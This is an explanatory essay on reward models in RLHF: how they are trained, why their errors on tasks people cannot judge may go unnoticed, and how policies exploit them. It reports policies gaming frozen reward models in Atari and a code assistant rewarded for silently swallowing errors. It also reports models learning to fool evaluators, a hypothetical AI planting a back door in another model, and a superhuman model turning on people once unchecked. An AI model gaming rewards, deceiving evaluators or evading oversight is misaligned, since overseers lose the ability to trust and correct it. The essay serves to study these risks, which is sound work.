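# Relying on reward models beyond their training data, and why their failures can go unnoticed

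## What does a reward model do, and when is it judging outside its training data?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores another model's outputs. Developers train it on judgements, usually made by people, about which of two outputs is better, and then use its scores in place of further judgements. The other model, called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

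Developers need such a stand-in because most useful tasks, such as writing an email or a business plan, don't come with a score the way a game of Go does. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed first learning from people what they want, then using reinforcement learning to find out how to achieve it. People then don't have to give feedback on every attempt, which matters because reinforcement learning needs a great many attempts. They also don't have to be able to do the task themselves, as long as judging a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues assume that this condition holds for many tasks, but don't claim it for all.

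Suppose a software company wants to improve its coding assistant. It shows reviewers a request, such as stopping a login page from accepting expired passwords, along with two code changes that each try to fulfil it. Each change is at most 100 lines long, so a reviewer can read both and pick the better one. After collecting 10,000 of these comparisons, the company trains a reward model on the reviewers' choices. A year later, the assistant is writing changes of 20,000 lines. The reviewers cannot check changes that long, and the company scores them with the same reward model.

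### From comparisons to a trained policy

The developer starts with a language model that already follows instructions and samples several answers to each prompt, which people then compare. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats the recipe for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model, as canonical. For InstructGPT, this stage used about 33,000 prompts, and labellers ranked four to nine answers to each. Ranking four answers yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so one prompt can supply many training examples. The labels are noisy, though. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites three RLHF projects in which annotators agreed with one another, or with the researchers, 63% to 77% of the time.

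The second step fits the scorer. Developers usually take a copy of the language model and add a small layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt and answer into a single number, $r$. To connect that number with the labels they use the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each item a hidden strength and takes the probability that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ to be $i$'s share of their combined strength. If each strength is $e^{r}$, that share works out as

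$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}.$$

The right-hand side is usually written as $\sigma(r_i-r_j)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1.

Training then looks for the scores under which the reviewers' actual choices were most probable. For a prompt $x$ with a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, the loss on the pair is

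$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

Suppose the reward model gives 2.0 to the first login fix and 0.5 to the second. The gap is 1.5, so the predicted probability that a reviewer prefers the first is $\sigma(1.5) \approx 0.82$. If the reviewer did prefer the first, the loss is $-\log 0.82 \approx 0.20$, and training barely changes the scores. If the reviewer preferred the second, the loss is about 1.70, and training changes the scores much more, because the change in the gap is proportional to the probability the model gave to the outcome that did not happen. That probability is 0.18 if the reviewer preferred the first fix and 0.82 if the reviewer preferred the second. If the two scores had been equal, the loss would have been 0.69 in either case.

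The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would have produced the same loss, so no particular value of $r$ means "correct" or "safe to merge". A score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers, and the training data consist of comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

In the third step the policy writes answers to a fresh set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning changes the policy $\pi$ to maximise

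$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average score, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The penalty averages, over the policy's own answers, the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become, and the developer sets its weight $\beta$. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy now writes the first login fix twenty times as often as the starting model did, that answer contributes a penalty of $0.1 \times \ln 20 \approx 0.3$, which is small compared with the 1.5 points that separate it from its rival. Developers include the penalty because a policy trained too hard against a reward model can keep gaining score while its real quality falls, which is called overoptimisation. The penalty measures only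 distance from the starting model, not the quality of the answers.

Developers can also use a reward model without reinforcement learning. In rejection sampling, the policy generates many answers to a prompt, and the developer keeps those the reward model scores highest and trains the policy on them with supervised fine-tuning. In both methods, the reward model's scores determine which outputs the policy will produce more of.

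### Where rewards come from in 2026

Learned preference scores are no longer the only reward used in training. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on training with small budgets, Verma (2026) distinguishes preference tuning, in which a learned judge scores the outputs, from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program does. The program may compare a final answer with the known one or run unit tests, which are small scripts that execute code and compare the results with the expected values. In Lambert's example, the request is for a function that returns Fibonacci numbers. The reward is 1 if the function returns 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10, and 0 otherwise. Most such set-ups have no reward model. Training with verifiable rewards produced the reasoning models of 2025, and its share of the computing budget has grown since.

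Programs cannot check every kind of answer. Lambert contrasts the Fibonacci function with a request to explain opportunity cost, which has no definitive correct answer and has to be scored on clarity, completeness and helpfulness. Developers still learn the reward for such qualities from preferences, and the September 2026 revision of Lambert's book describes reasoning models as still using large amounts of RLHF. DeepSeek R1, the open model that popularised verifiable rewards, finished its training with both methods, using programs to score reasoning problems and preference reward models to score general requests. The Bradley-Terry formula also remains in use. *CDRRM* (2026), a paper on generating grading criteria, treats it as the standard for pairwise reward modelling but describes the resulting scorer as opaque and easy to exploit.

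A rubric, a list of written criteria for one prompt, is a third source of reward, between preferences and programs. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used these checklists as the training signal, with off-the-shelf language models deciding how well an answer met them. Lambert reproduces one instruction for writing rubrics, which specifies 7 to 20 items per science question, with weights from 1 to 5 for things a good answer contains and negative weights for common mistakes. Rubrics make a score easier to inspect, since a developer can see which items an answer failed. But the scorer is still learned, because a model has to predict whether an answer "demonstrates" or "conveys" what an item requires. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), both the model that writes the rubric and the model that applies it learn from the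 same kind of pairwise preferences as a Bradley-Terry scorer. The criteria can also be wrong. *C2* (2026) argues that most earlier methods assumed the rubric was right, and it trains its grader to reject bad ones.

The invented company could use all three sources. Unit tests would show whether a change breaks behaviour that somebody thought to test, and a rubric could cover whether error messages are clear. The company had been relying on its reviewers to judge whether a change is secure, whether other engineers can maintain it and whether it does what the requester meant. It now relies on a model of those reviewers to judge these things.

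### What counts as checking

Direct evaluation means judging an actual output by a procedure that people have reason to trust, such as expert review, a test or an experiment. The result is the best available estimate of the ground truth, which is the correct judgement of that output. A reviewer who reads both login fixes evaluates them directly, and so does a unit test, for the behaviour it covers. A reward model's score predicts what such a procedure would find. A language model's mark is also a prediction, even if the model first writes a page of sensible-sounding criticism, unless somebody has established that its marks can be trusted on outputs of that kind.

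(Casper and colleagues use "direct evaluation" in another sense, for comparing a reward model with a known true reward function. Here the thing under evaluation is always the output.)

An output is in-distribution for a reward model if it comes from the same source as the training examples, and out-of-distribution if it does not. A distribution shift is a difference between the training examples and the outputs being judged. Leike and colleagues warned in 2018 that machine-learning models typically give meaningful predictions only on inputs from the distribution they trained on. They saw this as a particular problem for reward models, which also have to score behaviour the policy has never shown, high if it is good and low if it is bad. They knew of no principled solution, but they mentioned two stopgaps, which were to detect unfamiliar cases and hand them to a person, or to widen the training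 data until it covers everything relevant. Both need somebody who can judge the added cases correctly.

### Three ways to leave the training data

One shift comes from training itself. The reviewers compared answers from the starting model, and reinforcement learning then moves the policy towards whatever scores well, including kinds of answer that the starting model rarely or never wrote. The company's assistant might start to wrap every login fix in elaborate error handling because the reward model happens to score it highly. Casper and colleagues describe the reward model as typically inaccurate off-distribution, which is where training will move the policy. The usual remedy is to pause after some amount of training, collect fresh comparisons of the policy's current answers and refit. Refitting too often wastes labels, while waiting too long leaves the policy training on unreliable scores.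 Refitting can also miss errors, because features that the reward model undervalues gradually vanish from the policy's answers, and labellers then have no chance to correct the mistake. But the reviewers are still looking at login fixes of under 100 lines, so a new label takes them as long as an old one did and deserves as much trust.

Prompts can change while the policy stays the same. A reward model trained on Python code changes might be used to score Rust, or one trained on English conversations might be used to rank answers in Korean. The remedy is again to buy the missing labels. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), for instance, is an open collection of human preference labels across diverse tasks and languages. Lambert puts the price of one human preference label in 2026 at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten. At ten dollars each, a thousand new comparisons by people who read Rust cost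 $10,000, a small part of a large training project's budget. Scarce specialists charge more, and a field that only a few dozen people understand begins to resemble the next case, so the boundary between the two is not sharp.

The remaining shift occurs when tasks become too hard for the labellers to judge. Leike and colleagues listed several reasons why a person may be unable to judge an outcome: it may be highly technical, like machine code; very complex, like a corporate network; or slow to show its effects, like a new gene released into an ecosystem. More time does not always help. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Saunders and others in which evaluators missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries, even with unlimited time. They also cite evidence that people overlook security holes in code written with AI assistants.

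The 20,000-line changes are an example of this. Suppose a reviewer needs fifteen minutes to compare two 100-line changes. If the time grew in proportion to length, comparing two 20,000-line changes would take 50 hours, more than a working week for a single label. It would probably take even longer, because faults in a large change often lie in how distant parts interact. The company could still ask its reviewers for a verdict after fifteen minutes, but their labels would record which change looked better on a skim, and a reward model trained on them would learn to predict that. The company therefore has to choose between cheap labels that may well be wrong and trustworthy labels that are too expensive to buy by the thousand. It did not face this choice with drift or new kinds of prompt.

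Casper and colleagues class the shifts that arise from training the policy and reward model together as tractable, meaning that better methods within RLHF could fix them. They class people's inability to evaluate difficult tasks as fundamental, so overcoming it would take something other than RLHF. Assuming that judging is easier than doing does not help much, because reviewing 20,000 lines may well be easier than writing them and still be more than any reviewer can manage.

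Labels need not come from people. Lambert puts the cost of a preference label from a strong AI model at under a cent, and such a model will label a pair of 20,000-line changes as readily as a pair of short ones. By his rule of thumb, though, AI labels are less noisy than human labels but more biased, so their errors tend to run in the same direction and do not average out as the number of labels grows. If nobody can check a change, an AI labeller's verdict on it is also an unchecked prediction, and collecting ten thousand such verdicts does not show whether the labeller is right.

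The three shifts can also happen together. By the time the assistant writes 20,000-line changes, it has had a year of further training, and customers are using it with new programming languages. The company can fix the drift on short changes and the gaps in language coverage with a few weeks of labelling. But people can't judge the long changes, so the company has to hope that a reward model trained on work they could judge will still rank these changes correctly. Researchers study this problem as easy-to-hard generalisation.

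## Why would a failure of generalisation go unnoticed?

Suppose the company's reward model ranks 20,000-line changes badly. The assistant's average score still rises, and the reward model still agrees with reviewers on short changes as often as it did a year ago. Neither figure depends on whether the long changes are good. Someone would have to judge a few long changes properly to notice the problem, but the company turned to the reward model because judging them was too expensive.

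### Where the concern comes from

Jan Leike, the first author of the 2018 reward-modelling proposal, called this situation "flying blind" in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). The essay defends OpenAI's strategy for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Critics had objected that nobody knows how well generalisation will work in future systems. Leike agreed, and thought the objection didn't go far enough. He argued that if developers mainly rely on generalisation and stop evaluating what their systems do, they can't know whether it still works, possibly until far too late. He wanted them to avoid relying on it at all unless they had a much better reason than that it seemed to work well. He had expressed the idea earlier, in a March 2022 remark included in the collection *lessons from jan leike*, which said that people who can't evaluate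 what an AI system is doing don't know whether it is behaving as they intended.

Leike objected only to some kinds of generalisation. In ordinary reward modelling, developers randomly select episodes from all the training tasks for people to label, so the labelled episodes are a fair sample of the others. He wanted something similar after deployment, with every highly capable system keeping "some probability of being supervised".

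In July 2023 Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, said in the podcast episode *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* that he had originally planned to avoid depending on generalisation beyond the training distribution, which in neural networks "doesn't work so well" and is "poorly understood". By then his team had started to ask whether researchers could come to understand it. One result was weak-to-strong generalisation, a method that trains a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels in the hope that it outperforms the supervisor. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike wrote that applying the method to tasks nobody can evaluate means taking, to some extent, a "leap of faith on generalization", and added that "personally I am not a fan".

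### The argument in steps

Leike's remark compresses several claims that need different kinds of support. Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. A developer trains a reward model on outputs that people can judge, and uses it on outputs that they can't judge at reasonable cost.
2. Many scoring rules fit the training judgements about equally well and still disagree about the outputs in use.
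3. So the rule that training happens to produce may be wrong about those outputs.
4. The developer's measurements all come from outputs like the training examples, or from the reward model itself.
5. Those measurements would look the same whether the rule was right or wrong about the outputs in use.
6. So a failure would not show up in anything the developer measures.
7. Improving a system step by step takes a measure of whether each change helped.
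8. So the developer can't improve the reward model step by step on the outputs it now scores.

The claim in steps 1 to 3 is that generalisation may fail, in steps 4 to 6 that the failure would be invisible, and in steps 7 and 8 that improvement would stall. One of these claims can be true without the others. Generalisation can fail visibly, as when an assistant's code does not compile. It can also succeed without anyone being able to confirm it, in which case the developer still can't tell whether the reward model has generalised. Evidence that reward models usually generalise well is a reason to expect fewer failures, but it would not make a failure any easier to see.

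The conclusion also depends on what the developer does. If the developer directly evaluates some of the outputs in use, step 4 is false and the conclusion no longer follows.

### Two rules that agree on every short change

A hypothetical example shows how a failure can be invisible. Faults in a code change can be local or distant. A local fault is one that a reader can find within a single stretch of 100 lines, such as an expiry date compared the wrong way round. A distant fault involves lines too far apart to fit in any such stretch. For instance, one edit might drop a check on expired passwords because another file does the same check, while an edit 8,000 lines later removes the check from that other file.

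Now take two scoring rules. The thorough rule subtracts a point for every fault of either kind. The local rule subtracts a point for every local fault and ignores distant ones. If $a$ is the number of local faults and $d$ the number of distant faults, both rules have the form

$$r_w = -a - w\,d,$$

with $w=1$ for the thorough rule and $w=0$ for the local rule. Here are their scores for two short changes and two long ones.

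| Change | Lines | Local faults | Distant faults | Thorough rule | Local rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short 1 | 80 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Short 2 | 95 | 3 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Long 1 | 20,000 | 3 | 9 | −12 | −3 |
| Long 2 | 20,000 | 6 | 1 | −7 | −6 |

On the short pair, both rules score the first change two points higher, which the Bradley-Terry formula turns into a probability of 0.88 that a reviewer prefers it. On the long pair, the thorough rule gives a probability of 0.99 that a reviewer prefers Long 2, while the local rule gives a probability of 0.95 for Long 1. Both probabilities are far from 0.5, so the company could not spot the wrong prediction by looking for probabilities close to 0.5.

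The usual safeguard is to hold back some of the comparisons, say 1,000 of the 10,000, and test the reward model on them after training. Write $c_i$ for the change the reviewer chose in pair $i$ and $k_i$ for the one the reviewer rejected. Held-out accuracy is then

$$\text{acc}(r) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[r(c_i) > r(k_i)\big],$$

the share of pairs in which the chosen change gets the higher score. Every change in the held-out set has at most 100 lines, so $d=0$ and both rules give it the same score. Replacing one rule with the other therefore leaves each term of the sum unchanged. If the thorough rule matches the reviewers on 720 of the 1,000 pairs, the local rule matches them on the same 720.

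A larger test set of short changes wouldn't help the company tell the two rules apart, because both have the same accuracy on short changes. An accuracy of 72% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 pairs and about 0.14 with 100,000, so the company would only get a more precise estimate of that shared accuracy. Any other statistic computed from scores and labels on short changes would also be the same for both rules.

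The training loss doesn't distinguish between the rules either, because it depends on $w$ only through $w\,d$, which is zero for every training example. The gradient with respect to $w$ is therefore zero, and $w$ stays at its initial value. Many developers also use weight decay, which steadily shrinks parameters. In this toy model it would push $w$ towards zero, which is the local rule. Long 1 scores $-3-9w$ and Long 2 scores $-6-w$, so Long 1 ranks higher only if $w$ is below $0.375$. The reviewers' 10,000 comparisons contain no information about whether $w$ should be above or below that value.

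But one trustworthy verdict on the two long changes would count heavily against one of the rules. The company can learn something from fewer than 10,000 labels, as long as they are on long changes.

The construction proves that a failure of this kind can be invisible, but it doesn't show how often such failures occur. The rules in the construction also agree exactly on short changes, whereas two real reward models would agree only approximately.

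### What a guarantee would need

Learning theory has a general result on how far accuracy in one setting can guarantee accuracy in another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, study classifiers that give one of two answers. This fits the example if the input is a pair of changes and the answer is which one is better. The source is the setting that supplied the labels, here pairs of short changes, and the target is the setting of use, here pairs of long ones. Write $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ for the rates at which a rule $h$ gives the wrong answer in each. For every rule in the class $\mathcal{H}$ that the learner can choose from,

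$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda.$$

The middle term measures how different the two settings are from the point of view of these rules. Take any two rules in the class and compare how often they disagree on source inputs with how often they disagree on target inputs. Half the divergence is the largest such gap. The last term is the smallest combined error that any single rule achieves,

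$$\lambda = \min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\big[\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_T(h)\big].$$

The proof is short. Let $h^*$ be the rule that achieves this minimum. If $h$ is wrong on a target pair, then either $h^*$ is wrong there too or the two rules disagree, so the target error of $h$ is at most the target error of $h^*$ plus the rate of disagreement. That rate can exceed the rate of disagreement on the source by at most half the divergence. And whenever two rules disagree on a source pair, one of them is wrong, so their disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors. Adding these up gives the bound. (The full theorem has a further term for estimating the divergence from a finite sample, which shrinks as the sample grows.)

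In the example, the thorough and local rules never disagree on short pairs. If they disagree on 40% of long pairs, half the divergence is at least 0.40. With a source error of 0.28, the theorem's upper limit on the error for long pairs is then at least $0.68+\lambda$. Tossing a coin has an error of 0.5, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the reward model does better than chance. The reward model may still be accurate on long changes, because its error can be below the limit.

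Estimating the divergence requires no labels. Anyone who has both rules can run them on many long changes and count the disagreements, which would at least show that one of them must often be wrong. Estimating $\lambda$ does require labels on long pairs, because it includes $\varepsilon_T(h^*)$, the share of those pairs on which the best rule gives the wrong answer. Suppose the quality of a long change depends largely on whether engineers can safely undo it, and no rule in the class tracks this. Then even the best rule might be wrong on 45% of long pairs. If undoing hardly matters, the figure might be 5%. The long changes and the labels on short ones are the same in both cases, so the company can't work out from those data which case it is in.

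Ben-David and colleagues are most interested in the case where $\lambda$ is small, and there is often good reason to expect that. Their example is a spam filter trained on one group's email and used for a new person. People generally agree on what counts as spam, so one filter could work for both. The company would need a similar reason to think that the same standard of good code applies at both lengths and that its reward model can represent that standard. This reason would have to come from knowledge of software, because the comparisons don't provide it.

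### Does ordinary training produce such different rules?

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that real training procedures can return predictors that perform equally well in the training domain but behave very differently elsewhere. They call a procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that perform equally well on held-out data from the training domain.

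The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is a simulated epidemic. The model has two parameters, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average number of days $D$ for which a person stays infectious. While almost everybody is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so the early case counts can be used to estimate only that difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 a day with ten infectious days gives growth of 0.2 a day, and so does a rate of 1.2 with one infectious day. But at the epidemic's peak, the equations give about 30% of the population infected at once for the first pair and about 1.5% for the second. D'Amour and colleagues obtained fits whose predicted peaks lay orders of magnitude apart, depending on the starting value of $D$ used in the fitting. They had generated the data from the same model they were fitting, so the disagreement did not come from using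 the wrong model.

They then turned to real genetic data. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait by adding up the effects of many genetic variants. Neighbouring variants tend to occur together, so researchers group them into clusters and use one variant to represent each. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure that differed in which variant represented each cluster, using a mostly British population from the UK Biobank. All 1,000 performed about equally well on held-out British data. Their performance varied far more on people outside that population, and a predictor's rank on the British data hardly predicted its rank on those people. The rank correlation was 0.135, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. The standard method for choosing variants did slightly better than the rest on British data, but no better outside that population.

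Neural networks behaved similarly. The researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the arbitrary choices in training, and all 50 had nearly the same accuracy on the standard test, about 75.9%. Across image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records, such near-identical models differed on stress tests, which check behaviour that ordinary held-out data don't cover. The experiments show that equal held-out accuracy is weak evidence of equal behaviour elsewhere. However, none of these models was a reward model, and today's language models have had far more pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text), which may narrow the range of rules that further training can produce. The researchers could see the differences because they had labels for the new population and the stress tests. The company has no such labels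 for long changes.

Some failures are the same in every training run. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks predicted cancer in the training images, so any classifier that aimed for the best held-out accuracy had to use them. The reviewers' preferences could mislead a reward model in the same way. For an 80-line fix, copying a few lines of existing code may be safer than altering a shared file, and reviewers may rightly prefer it. But a 20,000-line change that does this everywhere is very hard to maintain. If the company trained ten reward models and compared their scores on long changes, it might notice an underspecified rule because the scores would disagree. But if all ten had learned to reward copied code, they would all score these changes too highly, and the comparison would not reveal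 the error.

### Improving without a measure

Leike's optimism in 2022 rested partly on iteration. He wrote in his essay that a hard problem becomes more tractable when developers have a basic system that works, even if only just, and a metric for whether a change is an improvement. OpenAI had both for InstructGPT and ChatGPT. By measuring which answers people preferred, its researchers could compare data mixes, settings and training methods and keep what worked. Leike expected models to learn to fool human evaluators at some point, but thought the metric had been very valuable in the meantime.

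The company measures accuracy on short changes but not on long ones. Suppose it trains five candidate reward models and keeps the one with the highest accuracy on short changes. If its situation resembles the genetic one, where the correlation was 0.135, this choice will do little to improve accuracy on long changes. The company could select models this way for a year and improve its accuracy on short changes every month, yet make no progress on long changes, which are the task it cares about.

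Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked of tasks without labels, "How do we even know that we're making progress at all?" He thought developers could know to some extent. They can run code and see what happens, or pay people with more expertise for better labels, though he expected both methods to stop working as tasks get harder. They can also deliberately add a flaw to an output. If an engineer removes a security check from a 20,000-line code change, the altered version is very probably worse, even if nobody knows how good the original was. Developers can then label which version is better without reviewing all 20,000 lines.

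Tampering would distinguish the two scoring rules. If the engineer plants one distant fault, the score under the thorough rule drops by a point and the score under the local rule stays the same. A test like this makes step 4 of the argument false with modest effort. But the engineer can plant only kinds of fault that somebody has thought of, and Leike warned that the choice of flaws matters a great deal and that it is hard to make them natural. A reward model might catch every planted fault and miss the ones that the assistant produces.

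*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), an essay adapted from an internal document at the AI developer Anthropic, makes the same link between checking and improving. Its author argues that when people can read a transcript and judge it, developers have ground truth and can iterate until they have fixed the problems they found. The author did not think that AI had yet outgrown this kind of checking. AI help was useful with some long transcripts because the model did so much in them, but humans could still understand all of it. The company can run into trouble well before AI work exceeds human understanding, because its reviewers could understand any part of a 20,000-line change and still not have time to check the whole.

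### Past success and everyday use

All machine learning involves generalisation. A spam filter, for example, judges messages it has never seen, but its owner can draw a random sample of this week's messages, read them and count the mistakes. Leike accepted this kind of generalisation because somebody can measure it. He worried about cases, such as reward models on hard tasks, where the outputs in use differ from the labelled ones and nobody checks them.

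Neural networks have also generalised well in cases where nobody had planned for it. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions almost entirely in English, but it also followed them in other languages. Leike told Filan that it sometimes made odd mistakes, such as writing a summary in English when asked for one in German. Refusals carried over less well. ChatGPT had learned to refuse to help with crimes, but people could get around this by asking it to play a role. Leike did not know why one behaviour carried over and the other did not, and he doubted that anyone did. In both cases people found out by looking at the answers, which they could easily judge. Successes and failures on tasks that nobody can judge go unrecorded, so the known track record comes from tasks that are easier to judge.

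Even so, success on similar shifts is evidence. The company could test whether its reward model stays accurate on changes of 200, 400 and 800 lines. If comparing two 100-line changes takes fifteen minutes and the time grows in proportion to length, a 400-line pair takes an hour and a 1,600-line pair takes four. In the construction above, 400-line changes can already contain distant faults, so the construction fails as it stands, because a few hundred comparisons at that length could begin to distinguish the two rules.

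However, the construction can be rebuilt by defining a distant fault as one that spans more than 1,600 lines. The two rules then agree on everything that the reviewers can still check. There is a reason to expect trouble near the limit of what people can check, even if a sudden break at exactly 1,600 lines looks contrived. Most engineers would reasonably expect accuracy that stayed level from 100 to 1,600 lines to stay level for a while beyond. But the training labels record what reviewers preferred, so a reward model that had learned to predict what reviewers notice would fit them at least as well as one that had learned to recognise good code. On short changes, reviewers notice most of what matters, so the two models would give nearly the same scores. Their scores would start to differ where reviewers start to miss things, which is also where the company loses the ability to check.

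How much a past success proves also depends on how the new case differs from the old ones. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, an essay by a former neural-network researcher, illustrates this with a model trained on forks with three and five tines. A four-tined fork is new but falls between familiar examples. A two-tined wooden fork, seen from below against the light, is new in several ways at once, though both forks count as out-of-distribution. By this standard, a Rust change of 80 lines is close to the company's data, while one of 20,000 lines is far beyond them in length, which is what makes it hard to judge. The essay offers the fork as a loose analogy and reports no measurements of reward models.

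Real-world use reveals many faults that checks miss, because customers complain when software breaks. If a change stops people from logging in, the company will know within the hour. Use is a less reliable test when the harm is slow, rare or hard to trace. The missing check on expired passwords causes no complaint until somebody exploits it, and perhaps not even then. Leike's 2022 essay discusses a hypothetical drug whose side effects appear too slowly for human trials to detect, designed by an AI system that can't explain how the drug works. Leike also writes that nutritional supplements, which have a great many users, frequently lack the benefits or ingredients their makers claim but sell anyway, because a proper test takes laboratory equipment and buyers can only take the product and see how they feel.

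Some outputs are also unsafe to try out. Running a program to check whether it contains a trojan, which is hidden malicious code, may cause the harm that the test was meant to prevent. Leike describes a harder case, in which an AI system writes the training code for another model and plants a back door in that model by controlling only the random numbers. An evaluator who didn't know that this was possible would miss it. His essay on weak-to-strong generalisation suggests that a superhuman model would understand when people could no longer check its outputs, and that this would be a natural moment for it to turn on them. But failures can go unnoticed without any such intention, as in the password example, where nobody is hiding anything.

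### Could researchers understand generalisation well enough to trust it?

The most serious alternative to checking everything is to learn how models generalise and predict where they will go wrong. According to Leike, Sutskever had been pressing this question inside OpenAI, and Collin Burns led the team that took it up. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) are hopeful because a strong model has already learned a great deal in pretraining. If it can write complicated code, it should also represent internally, to some degree, whether that code does what the user asked. The labels then only have to indicate which part of what the model has already learned the developer is asking about, rather than teach it what good code is.

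For the two scoring rules, this is a claim about the starting value of $w$. The reviewers' comparisons provide no evidence about distant faults, but a model pretrained on millions of discussions of software failures might treat a fault the same way however far apart its parts are. Pretraining would then supply the information missing from the labels. D'Amour and colleagues note that epidemiologists similarly use data on patients and on contact patterns to pin down parameters that early case counts can't.

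But pretraining also supplies other ideas that fit the labels. A model that has read millions of code reviews, for example, has a good idea of what reviewers approve of. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that a strong student could learn to imitate its supervisor, errors included. They add that imitation may be a greater danger in future than in their experiments, since future models will probably represent human behaviour very well, while their own strong models may not have already learned how a small model errs. So the hope depends on whether the model learns "this is good" or "a person would say that this is good" from the labels, and on whether developers can influence which one it learns.

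Researchers can study this problem by staging it on tasks where the answers are known. They train a large model on labels from a small model, or only on problems that the small model gets right, and then measure its performance against correct answers that were not used in training. Burns and colleagues had partial success with this method, with the weakest results on reward modelling. They state that they evaluated against the correct answers many times while refining their methods, though they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks as a safeguard. A developer would not have those answers for tasks that nobody can judge, and their absence causes the problem. A method that works in these experiments must also generalise to tasks where the supervisor is human and the answers are unknown.

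A researcher who had predicted the outcomes of fifty different distribution shifts before looking, and been right nearly every time, would have earned some trust on the fifty-first. That record may be a better one to rely on than the company's. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay from late 2025, lists this sort of "generalization science" among the things the field still needed. It proposes building the science partly with model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately make misbehave in ways they know how to detect.

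Leike saw uses for this research that don't require anyone to trust generalisation they can't check. In his conversation with Filan, he suggested training one model on easy tasks and having it generalise to hard ones, and training another on the judgements of people who evaluate the hard tasks with AI assistance. Each model's answers could then be checked against the other's. If they disagreed about a 20,000-line change, the company would know that at least one was wrong and could spend its limited review time on that change. If they agreed, both might be right, or both might have learned to produce what reviewers like to see.

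## What goes wrong when a policy is trained hard against a reward model?

Training a policy against a reward model searches for outputs that score highly. It finds both good outputs and outputs that the reward model overrates. This is easy to see in video games, where an experimenter can look up the true score.

### A frozen reward model in Atari games

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play nine Atari games without showing them the score. The agents' rewards came from a reward model trained on up to 6,800 comparisons between clips of play about 1.7 seconds long. In most runs, a program made these comparisons using the game's own points, so they contained no human error. The agent and the reward model trained side by side, with new labels on the agent's latest play added throughout.

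The researchers then took the reward model from the most successful run of each game, froze it and trained a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where it found loopholes that sharply raised the reward model's score while the game score collapsed. Leike and colleagues, who reprinted the curves in their 2018 proposal, thought better reward models could fix such loopholes in principle, but called the question of whether this would work in practice "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling".

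Each frozen reward model had already guided one agent to a good score, so it must have been reasonably accurate about that agent's play. The second agent learned separately and reached behaviour that nobody had corrected. When labelling continued during training, Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary dips in the game score but no lasting exploitation, because the annotator could mark down a loophole as soon as the agent began to use it often.

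### How a rare error becomes the usual output

This can happen even to a reward model that looks excellent. Suppose the company's reward model scores short code changes from 0 to 1 and correctly gives ordinary changes 0.5. But one in 10,000 changes from the starting model catches every error and silently discards it, so the program never seems to fail. The reward model gives this change 1 when it should give it 0. The company's 10,000 comparisons contain about two such changes, and a held-out set of 1,000 pairs has an 82% chance of containing none.

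If training worked perfectly, the KL-penalised objective from the first section would produce the policy

$$\pi(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this shift by its statistical name, exponential tilting. Bad changes score 0.5 more than ordinary ones, so training multiplies their odds by $e^{0.5/\beta}$.

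| Penalty weight | Odds multiplied by | Share of bad changes | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.03% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 148 | 1.5% | 0.507 | 0.493 |
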